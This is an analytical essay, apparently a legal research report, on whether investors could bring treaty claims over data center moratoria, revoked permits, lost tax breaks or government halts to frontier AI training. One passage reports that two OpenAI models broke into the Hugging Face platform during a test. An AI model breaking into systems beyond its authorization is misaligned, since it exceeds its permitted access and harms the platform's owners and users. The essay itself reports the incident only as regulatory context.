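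In 2024 an environmental court in Santiago, Chile, partly reversed a permit already granted for a Google data center because the review had not properly considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google said it would redesign the project to use air cooling, which needs far less water. WilmerHale cites a partial revocation in Chile as a sign that treaty disputes over withdrawn approvals will become more common. The example gives only modest support to that forecast, because a court that corrects a flawed review after hearing the parties is in a different position from a government that gives in to protesters, as Peru did in *Bear Creek*. Google could also still apply for a better project on the same site.

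### New York's pause and Illinois's tax suspension

New York was the first US state to halt data center permits statewide. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that on June 4, 2026, the legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul chose not to sign it, and on July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which covers only data centers above 50 megawatts.

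The order is narrower than the word "moratorium" implies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), it pauses certain state environmental approvals but not local permits, so its effect on a project depends on which approvals the project needs. Cuddy & Feder, another law firm, notes that the order also applies to pending applications that the environmental agency had not yet deemed complete. Developers with such applications resemble the German offshore wind applicants, although Germany cancelled applications rather than pausing them.

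During the pause, the state's Department of Public Service must study how data centers affect energy demand, water and air quality. The order therefore has a stated reason and an agency responsible for the research, both of which a tribunal would look for after *Windstream*. The main risk is delay. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a one-year pause, which would end in July 2027, but Cuddy & Feder reads the order as withholding permits until the study is done. If the study runs late, developers will not know when they can proceed, the same problem Windstream had in Ontario.

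The order also directs the state to prepare a framework for what developers should offer local communities, such as infrastructure, childcare and local hiring. WilmerHale suggests that a pause can give governments leverage in negotiations over these benefits. Using a pause this way is legitimate if the state sets the same terms for everyone, but it would be harder to defend if officials withheld a finished study while they bargained with one company.

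Anderson Kill (2026) warns that the environmental agency might apply the pause to permit renewals for ongoing construction more broadly than the order's text supports. A developer with a partly finished building could lose far more from such a reading than one that owns only undeveloped land.

Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop all new data centers until Congress passes laws that protect the public from the dangers of AI. An identical bill followed in the House in June. Bills that fail or stall don't deprive investors of anything, but they affect what later investors can say they expected. A company that buys land for a US data center today can hardly argue that a moratorium was unforeseeable.

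In February 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker announced a two-year suspension of state tax incentives for new data centers, starting July 1. Because the suspension targets new developments and came with more than four months' notice, it avoids most of what tribunals criticized in Spain. The difficult cases involve companies that had bought land or signed construction contracts by February but had not yet qualified for the incentive. In New York, Hochul has talked with lawmakers about ending the sales-tax exemption and other subsidies, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. Ending them would require legislation.

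### Three counties in court

Developers have challenged several local moratoria in American courts. At least for now, the three best-known disputes have ended in the developers' favor, each for a different reason.

Hill County, Texas, voted three to two on May 12, 2026, to adopt a one-year moratorium. It affected a 1,235-megawatt data center planned by RCM Hill, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The company had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million and had obtained planning approvals from the Texas grid operator. RCM Hill stated in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) that it had spent nearly $1 million over 16 months.

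RCM Hill sued the county and three members of its governing board in federal court for $100 million. It argued that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no power to zone land. It also said the moratorium kept it from meeting its obligations to four landowners, according to Lakelander (2026). K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) classifies the suit as a takings claim.

On June 4 the county repealed the moratorium unanimously and adopted a checklist for developers instead. County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the board, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that he considered the checklist legally safer. RCM Hill then dropped its suit in return for $100,000 toward its legal fees, the local broadcaster KXXV reported.

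No court decided whether the county owed RCM Hill anything. The company had claimed about a hundred times what it had spent, and a land contract with private sellers is not a promise from the state. But the county's legal authority was doubtful from the start, and a rural county may be unable to accept even a small chance of losing $100 million. The dispute is an example of regulatory chill without a treaty, although the threatened measure may well have been unlawful.

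The second dispute, in Chatham County, North Carolina, is much better documented. On February 11, 2026, the county board halted permits for data centers and cryptocurrency mining for 12 months. Eco TIP West, which owned an industrial site there, had been planning a 750-megawatt data center with cryptocurrency mining. It says it had spent over $11 million on the plans.

Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) cites nearly every kind of state act short of a contract. The county had rezoned the area for heavy industry in 2018 to attract employers, and the site was in a state program that advertises land as ready for development. The county's development agency had encouraged the project. Most importantly, the county planning department issued a numbered zoning document for these parcels in October 2025. An addendum the next day confirmed that data processing was allowed there "by right", meaning without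 a special permit.

The company got this document in a way that recalls *Thunderbird*. Its lawyer told the county that it needed an answer by 5:30 that afternoon to keep its place in the utility's queue for power. The written request, as the company quotes it, described data processing and hosting "comparable to a modern data center" and did not mention cryptocurrency mining. But the company says its manager had explained the project to the county manager by telephone the day before. The county would have had some grounds to dispute the scope of its answer, though much weaker grounds than Mexico had.

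The company argued that the document was a development permit under state law and gave it a vested right to build. A state judge exempted the company from the moratorium (Law360, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*). In late October, county leaders joined campaigners in asking the governor for a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). A state measure might avoid some of the limits on county powers, but it would not necessarily defeat a right the company already has.

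Officials in Imperial County, California, approved what would be the largest data center in the state and then turned against it (Brennan (2026), in *This rural, California county approved a massive new data center*). The county adopted an emergency moratorium to gain time to study large data centers. In September 2026 a court struck down the moratorium because the county had not shown the current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare that California law requires for an emergency measure (Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

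Imperial County needed evidence of a present danger to justify its pause, which is a stricter standard than investment tribunals have required. Ontario, for example, needed only a genuine gap in knowledge. A pause to study an industry can therefore comply with a treaty and still be illegal under local law. On October 6, the county voted to reinstate a temporary freeze, according to Suzuki (2026), in *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*.

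The developer's victory was worth less than it seemed because the developer had lost its approval in a separate case. A judge ruled that the county had illegally shielded the nearly one-million-square-foot complex from state environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). An approval issued through the wrong procedure is a poor basis for a legitimate expectation, particularly when the developer's lawyers could have seen the problem.

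A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to another moratorium, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The judge left the developer free to sue again. But the suits are already influencing other governments. In North Carolina, Forsyth County's board rejected a moratorium after its attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

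So far, developers in these cases have mainly gained permission to continue rather than compensation for lost profits. That suits a company that still wants to build. It also limits the cost to a county that makes a mistake, if the county repeals the measure quickly.

### A Canadian ruling on power for computing

Courts have examined British Columbia's pause on electricity for cryptocurrency mining more closely than most halts on computing. Mining uses warehouses of specialized computers, so it needs much the same power and buildings as an AI data center. In December 2022 the province suspended new grid connections for miners for 18 months. The pause stopped 21 proposed projects with a combined demand of about 1,400 megawatts, but did not affect those already connected or close to it.

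Conifex, a Canadian forestry company that had moved into the business, had two projects among the 21. It asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to strike down the order, arguing that a public utility must serve all customers without undue discrimination and that the province could not single out one use of electricity. The court dismissed the case in 2024, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2025. The government had the statutory power to give the order, and it had reason to treat miners differently because they use enormous amounts of electricity and create few jobs.

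The case concerned whether the order was lawful, not whether Conifex deserved compensation. Conifex also had only pending requests for power, so the ruling does not show what a court would do for a company with a signed supply contract. Within those limits, the ruling helps governments considerably, because it allows them to distinguish between kinds of computing if they can explain why, and to act before the grid runs short.

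The province later turned the pause on new cryptocurrency connections into a permanent ban, while AI and other data centers had to compete every two years for a limited amount of power. A miner that had waited for the pause to end therefore could not get a new connection, which is a risk in any moratorium. Conifex could not bring a treaty claim over the ban because it is Canadian.

### Who could bring a treaty claim

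No investor appears to have filed a public treaty claim over a data center. The nearest case is probably *Huawei v. Sweden*, in which the Chinese telecommunications company is challenging its exclusion, on security grounds, from Sweden's 5G network. Huawei filed the claim in 2022, and it was still pending in June 2026.

A data center usually has many potential claimants. One company may own the land, another the building and a third the chips, while banks and bondholders provide much of the money. Borrowing for AI infrastructure reached at least $200 billion in 2025. Quinn Emanuel notes that many treaties count loans and bonds as investments, so a foreign lender might have its own claim even if the owner is local. But each claimant must separately meet the treaty's conditions on nationality and type of asset, and some treaties exclude certain debts. A lender may therefore have no claim even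 if it would lose money when the project fails.

Investors' nationality rules out treaty claims over more of the current data center investment than the size of the boom might suggest. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, back Stargate, a huge data center program in the United States. Neither Japan nor the United Arab Emirates has a treaty that would let its investors bring an arbitration claim against the US government.

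| Investor and host state | Direct treaty claim? | Main promise of fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese investor in the United States | No | None it can enforce itself |
| Emirati investor in the United States | No | None |
| Korean investor in the United States | Yes | Minimum standard of treatment |
| US investor in South Korea | Yes | Minimum standard of treatment |
| US investor in Britain | No | None |
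| US investor in India | No | None |
| US investor in Ireland | No | None it can enforce itself |
| US investor in Singapore | Yes | Minimum standard of treatment |
| US investor in Chile | Yes | Minimum standard of treatment |

The agreement between the United States and South Korea also protects investors less than it appears to. Since 2019 it has included a provision, also found in the CPTPP, that defeating an investor's expectations is not in itself a breach. Its security exception is self-judging, and a tribunal must accept it once the state invokes it. Governments increasingly treat computing power as a strategic asset, so a state might well invoke the exception in a dispute over a large data center.

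Companies can sometimes fill these gaps by investing through a third country. An American company could own its British data center through a subsidiary in Singapore, which has a treaty with Britain. It would have to set up this structure before a dispute became foreseeable, or risk having its claim dismissed, as Philip Morris's was against Australia. Some treaties also deny protection to a holding company that does no real business in its own country. With moratoria spreading, companies that already own sites may have little time left to reorganize.

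Quinn Emanuel and WilmerHale both expect data centers to produce treaty claims. The firms advise investors and would gain from such disputes, so their forecasts deserve somewhat less weight. Their account of the law is mostly careful. Quinn Emanuel, for example, says plainly that a treaty does not prevent a state from changing its laws.

The comparison with Spain is the least convincing part of the forecasts. WilmerHale suggests that the principles in the solar cases may also apply when a state withdraws incentives for data centers. But the claims against Spain relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers investments in the energy sector. A power plant built next to a data center might qualify, but the data center itself probably would not. Most American investors would be protected only by the minimum standard of treatment or would have no treaty to rely on. A wave of claims as large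 as the one Spain faced therefore seems unlikely, though individual claims over revoked permits are plausible.

### A half-built site

Suppose a foreign company is building a data center with two halls. It has every permit for the first hall and none for the second. It has spent $400 million on the first, which is half finished, and could recover $150 million by selling the land and equipment. The county has signed an agreement that reduces the company's taxes by $12 million a year for ten years once the first hall opens. An older treaty with a free-standing FET clause and no exclusion for taxes covers the company.

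**A one-year moratorium on new permits.** The first hall can go ahead, and the company has only a hope of building the second. A claim over the second hall would probably fail, even if officials had spoken warmly about expansion. The position changes if the first hall still needs a minor approval, such as a renewed permit for its backup generators. The whole site would then stand idle. If money costs the company 8% a year, the delay costs:

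$400 million × 0.08 = $32 million a year

A tribunal would probably accept a one-year moratorium on data centers if the government was doing the study it had promised. It would be less likely to accept a moratorium in its third year, or one where the government had refused a simple exemption for sites under construction. Such an exemption would be a small concession, since the government has already approved those buildings.

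**Revocation of the permit for the first hall.** This is the company's best claim. The permit named the company and the site, and the company spent heavily in reliance on it. If the county revoked it after protests without hearing the company, a tribunal could well find both unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. Since the hall never operated, the tribunal would probably award the wasted costs and not decades of forecast profits:

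$400 million − $150 million = $250 million

The reason for the revocation could change that figure a great deal. If a court cancelled the permit because the county had skipped an environmental review, as in Imperial County, the company might get the permit back after a proper review and lose only time. If the review ended in refusal, a tribunal might follow *MTD* and halve the damages because the company should have noticed the defect.

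**Loss of the tax break.** The signed agreement has a named party, a fixed amount and a fixed term, so it is stronger than anything most Spanish solar investors had. At a discount rate of 8%, its value on the day the hall opens is:

$12 million × (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.08 ≈ $81 million

If the company had relied only on a general tax exemption with no end date, it would probably recover nothing. The county might also argue that the state legislature, not the county, had ended the tax break. That could matter in a contract suit against the county, but not under the treaty, because the national government is responsible for the acts of both.

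If the company lost both the permit and the tax break, it could not recover both the $81 million and the $250 million. An award of its wasted costs would put it back where it was before it invested, and the tax break had value only if the hall opened.

Under a newer treaty such as the US–Korea agreement, the claim over the revoked permit would survive if the county had acted arbitrarily or denied the company a hearing. The tax claim would mostly disappear, because that agreement largely exempts taxes from its fair and equitable treatment obligation. A Japanese owner of the same site in the United States would have no treaty claim and would have to sue in an American court. A court may be the better route for a half-built data hall, because a judge can restore a permit within months, while a tribunal would take years to award money and the building would stand empty in the meantime.

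## A halt to frontier training, which needs no license

A developer may have permits for every building in a data center but no official document about the work done inside. Frontier training, the training of the most capable AI models, is lawful in most places because no law forbids it. If a government stopped it, the developer would have no revoked approval to show a tribunal, unlike Bear Creek in its claim against Peru. No tribunal is known to have ruled on such a halt, so the prospects of a claim must be inferred from cases about other industries.

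### What the law requires in December 2026

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. None of these duties requires a developer to get approval before it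 starts training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and adds a registration requirement that looks more like a license. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does not let a large developer "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The regulator can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, but the act does not provide for it to approve or reject training. The state opened a registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

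The European Union has the strongest powers, but they concern the market. The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the Commission's power under the AI Act to request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Article 93 does not mention training, though a broad reading of "mitigation measures" might cover further training of a model already on sale. A company that withdrew a model from Europe could keep training its successor.

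The Commission has started to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Asked in September about incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

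Other countries have general AI laws. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, cites those of Italy and South Korea, which ban some uses of AI and attach conditions to others. He adds that some countries may require a license to operate an AI platform. Such a license would cover offering a service, and no country is known to license frontier training itself.

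### Bills that would go further

The data center bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez have put before Congress would come closest to a national halt in the United States. Its sponsors call it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). However, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new AI data centers and the upgrading of existing ones, so developers could keep training on the chips they already had.

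The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect communities and the environment from data centers. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. The government would then review products before release, but not before training.

This design would be awkward to defend under the approach in *Windstream*, where Ontario was at fault for leaving its pause unresolved. Only Congress could end the American moratorium, so no agency could lift it by completing a study. But the bill does state what must happen before the moratorium can end, which Ontario never did clearly for its pause. The Associated Press judged in March that the bill was unlikely to advance (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026).

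Governor Hochul said in September that New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Requiring a way to shut a model down would not stop anyone from training one, but it would give the state a practical means of enforcing a halt.

### What the missing license means

The state's argument is that a license names a company, describes an activity and usually sets a term, and a developer has nothing like that for training. The earlier lack of rules did not help North Star in the snow crab case either.

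The new statutes do little to fill the gap. New York will publish a list of developers that have filed their statements, but the *Charanne* majority regarded a similar entry in Spain's register of solar plants as an administrative step. Developers can also hardly expect the rules to stay as they are, because both laws provide for possible changes. California's technology department must recommend every year whether to change which models and developers the law covers. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements and, from 2028, must issue an annual report that includes any changes to the law it recommends.

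An official letter might not help much either. A developer could ask a ministry to confirm that its next training run is lawful, but *Thunderbird* shows that such a letter protects only the activity the company described. Before training, a developer can state how much computing power it will use but cannot fully describe what the finished model will be able to do. If the model turned out to be much more dangerous than expected, the ministry could say it had approved something else.

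In Eftekhar's account of the investor's case, a company that invests where no AI rules exist plans its business around the existing legal framework, and strict new rules may then frustrate its expectations and raise its costs. Training was lawful, and the American AI Action Plan and Europe's InvestAI initiative both encouraged companies to build the computing power for it.

The investor could add that governments knowingly permitted frontier training. California and New York studied it, defined it and chose to require reports instead of permission. A developer that had filed every report could fairly say that the state had accepted its business on those terms.

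The state has the better argument on whether it may stop training. Allowing an activity under current rules does not promise that the rules will stay the same, and the government's encouragement was general promotion, which tribunals give little weight. The investor's argument is more useful against the way a state imposes a halt. A lawful business is protected from discrimination and arbitrary treatment even without a license, and *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* examined whether the packaging rules were arbitrary even though nobody had promised the company anything. The lack of a license may even help the developer slightly, because the government cannot argue that a permit had expired or that the developer had broken its conditions.

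Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026) reach a similar view in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*. They expect tribunals to let states restrict or prohibit a new technology that threatens security or lives, including where its risks are untested and need more investigation. They think claims have a better chance against restrictions that are sudden, retroactive or designed to favor domestic competitors. Two of them work for a law firm that advises investors, which makes their caution about investors' claims somewhat more credible.

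Their closest example of a halted technology business is Uber in Colombia. In December 2019, Uber notified Colombia of a treaty dispute over measures against its ride-hailing service, alleging unfair treatment and expropriation. A few months later, a Colombian court revoked the order against the company. Uber has registered no claim, so no tribunal has heard the dispute.

### What developers could foresee

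Methanex knew that regulators were watching gasoline additives, and Philip Morris had long faced tighter tobacco rules. Frontier developers are in a weaker position than either company in one respect, because some of the clearest warnings came from their own leaders.

The Sanders bill collects many of these warnings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that the world needed an effective global regulatory framework. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. In March 2023, more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories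 did not act quickly.

The sponsors of a moratorium chose these quotations to support it, and several of the quotations are conditional. A chief executive who would accept a pause that also bound foreign competitors has not predicted that one country, acting alone, would stop its own laboratories. The date of the investment also matters. A competent adviser would probably have warned anyone investing after March 2023 that a halt was a real possibility, but it is less clear that an adviser would have warned someone investing in 2019.

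The published safety frameworks may damage a claim more than the speeches do. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company's framework might say that a capability is too dangerous to develop without certain safeguards. If the government halted training because a model had reached that capability without them, the company would find it hard to call the decision irrational, since the government would be applying the company's own test.

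However, governments heard the same warnings, so one that had promoted AI for years could not easily explain an overnight ban by citing a letter from 2023. It would need to show what had changed, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face would be better evidence than another prediction. Such an incident would also make the case more like *Methanex*, where the additive was already in the water.

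### Voluntary pauses and official pressure

An investment treaty protects an investor from the conduct of the host state, so it does not cover a laboratory's own decision to stop training, whether made alone or by agreement with its competitors. A foreign shareholder who loses money may have a complaint against the directors, but not against the government, even if ministers publicly called for caution.

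The position changes when officials in effect make the decision. Under international law, a state can be responsible for what a company does on its instructions or under its direction, and it is always responsible for threats by its officials. In the dispute over Indian satellite spectrum, a state-owned company cancelled the contract at the government's direction, as White & Case note. In *Breyer*, even a published proposal could count as interference with signed contracts.

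A speech urging every laboratory to slow down would probably not amount to a state measure, but a letter telling one laboratory to stop by Friday or lose its electricity supply would in effect be one. In cases between these, a tribunal would probably ask whether officials had requested a specific step, set a deadline and made clear the consequences of refusing. A developer that had announced the pause as its own idea would have difficulty proving later that it had no choice.

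The EU's procedure could produce disputes of this kind. Before the Commission requests a measure, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider withdrew a model during those talks, the Commission could argue that the withdrawal was voluntary. That argument would be much weaker after a formal request, because a provider that refuses risks a fine.

American state law can also turn a company's promise into an obligation. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that fails to comply with its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. If the framework commits the company to stop training at a certain level of risk, the state can penalize it for continuing. Such a penalty would be a state act, but a poor basis for a treaty claim, because the company wrote the commitment and can change it if it publishes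 the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Whether the investment is in the right country

Most treaties cover only investments in the territory of the state that the investor is suing. A landfill or a wind farm usually meets this requirement, but a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others.

Lightfoot and colleagues describe two NAFTA cases that show the difficulty. In *Bayview v. Mexico*, the tribunal held that the agreement did not protect investors whose investments were wholly in their own country, even if another member's measures affected them. In *Apotex v. United States*, a company had done work in Canada to meet American rules for selling its medicines. The tribunal regarded the later sales as cross-border trade, not as an investment in the United States.

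If an American company trains a model in Texas and the EU orders the model's withdrawal, the data center in Texas is not an investment in Europe. The company's European subsidiary, local servers or customer contracts might be protected investments, but only if a treaty gives the company a claim. Its loss would then be the European business, not the cost of training.

A state that halts training on its own soil has no such defense against a foreign owner of the laboratory. The local company, the chips and the contracts for computing power would normally count as investments, but an unfinished model is less certain to. Lightfoot and colleagues think that software and other digital assets can qualify, but they found no award that had tested the point, and whether data can be an investment was still pending in a Canadian case over seismic surveys. A training run of a few months might also seem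 too short to be an investment by itself, but a tribunal would more likely treat it as part of the whole business.

Nationality reduces the exposure further. An American laboratory cannot bring a treaty claim against the United States, and neither can its Japanese or Emirati shareholders. A nationwide American halt could therefore lead to few treaty claims even if it were extremely expensive for the industry.

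### Four ways to halt training

Suppose a foreign company owns a laboratory and a data center in the state that imposes the halt, and an older treaty with a free-standing FET clause protects the company. The predictions here draw on other industries because no award deals with any of the four orders.

| Order | Investment most affected | Closest earlier case | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general cap on training | The local company, which loses its future training runs | *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* | Weak claim, except perhaps for money spent on a run already under way |
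| An order against one company | The local company and its unfinished model | *Bear Creek v. Peru* | Good claim if the state gave no hearing or had no evidence |
| An open-ended pause | The chips and the financing | *Windstream v. Canada* | Weak claim at first, stronger if the state neglects the pause |
| A ban that idles a subsidized data center | The building, the chips and the tax agreement | *Micula v. Romania* | Depends on what the agreement says about training |

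A general cap on the size of training runs leaves the company free to sell its existing models, so it is unlikely to amount to expropriation. The company's best complaint would be discrimination, for example if the limit were just above what the leading domestic laboratory used. A nearly complete run is harder to deal with. Germany could exempt almost finished wind farms without much weakening its reform, but an almost finished model may be what the government fears. A state that could not safely grant an exemption could still reimburse the company for the money wasted on the run.

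If the state ordered only one company to stop training, it would have to justify singling that company out, so the state's evidence and procedure would matter most. Incident reports filed under laws like SB 53 could supply the evidence. In a real emergency, the state could suspend training at once and hear the company within days, as Peru could have done. If the state let competitors with similar models continue, it would need to explain why.

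**An open-ended pause.** A wind farm site is still there when a moratorium ends, but AI chips lose value while they wait. Suppose the company's chips cost $2 billion and lose their value evenly over five years, or $400 million a year. If they stood idle for 18 months, the loss would be:

$400 million × 1.5 = $600 million

The company could probably use the chips to run existing models or rent them to others. If that recovered 70% of the loss, the pause would cost:

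$600 million × 0.30 = $180 million

That loss is 9% of what the chips cost, far too little to count as expropriation. But if the pause also covered running models, the chips would be worthless after five years. The government should therefore set its review dates by the life of the equipment, and it can defend a narrower pause for longer.

A tax agreement for a data center seldom promises that its owner may train models there. The owner would have a stronger case against a training ban if the agreement described the site as a training facility and required a minimum investment or number of jobs in return. A government that bans training should also release the owner from those targets, a step Romania failed to take in *Micula*.

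A general exemption gives the owner less. Virginia lets data center operators buy equipment free of sales tax if they meet investment and job targets. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) describes a proposal in the state senate to end the exemption on January 1, 2027, eight years early. A training ban would leave the exemption in place but make it useful only to operators that had other work for their computers. An operator that had already bought its chips would have received the tax benefit but would lose much of the work it bought them to do.

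If the company trained its models in another country, the state could not apply any of these orders to the training and could only keep the finished models off its market.

### Security defenses in other technology disputes

A government that halted frontier training might also invoke national security. Governments have raised that defense in several technology disputes, but tribunals have not ruled on it in the best-known ones.

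*Huawei v. Sweden*, the 5G case, is the most advanced of these cases. Huawei is reportedly claiming more than $625 million under the treaty between China and Sweden, and the case was still pending in June 2026. An award could show how much evidence of a future threat a tribunal requires, which would matter for AI because the worst harms feared from it have not happened.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, concerns control of a company. In September 2025, the Dutch government invoked an emergency law because it suspected that Wingtech was improperly moving production assets, money and intellectual property out of Nexperia. An interim chief executive took over, and most of the shares went into a trust. Wingtech gave notice of a treaty dispute, and Lightfoot and colleagues put the threatened claim at $8 billion. In spring 2026, the case was still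 before the Dutch courts, and no treaty arbitration was known to have begun.

American investors in Coupang, an online retailer, have threatened South Korea with a claim under its trade agreement with the United States. They allege that Korea punished Coupang's Korean subsidiary for a data breach more harshly than it treated comparable Korean and Chinese companies. They filed notices in January and February 2026, and the dispute had not moved past that stage in the latest reports, from that spring. The dispute is mainly about discrimination, so it is better evidence of the claim an AI laboratory might bring if it were singled out than of whether a security defense would succeed.

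Canada's order against Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, is closer to a halt. In June 2025, Canada told the company to stop all operations in the country because of the risk of espionage. Hikvision challenged the order in the Canadian Federal Court and threatened a treaty claim. Such a claim may be hard to win. According to White & Case, the tribunal in *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020) showed significant deference to Canada's decision, on security grounds, not to let a foreign investor take voting control of a telecommunications company.

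These disputes are mostly about who owns or could access a technology, whereas a halt to frontier training would be based on what the technology might do. A government that stopped every laboratory for safety reasons could rely on its ordinary police powers and might not need a security exception. One that stopped only foreign laboratories would need the exception much more, and would have to explain why the same training was safe when domestic laboratories did it. But under a clause that lets the state judge its own security needs, such as the one in the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, it might never have to give a tribunal that explanation.
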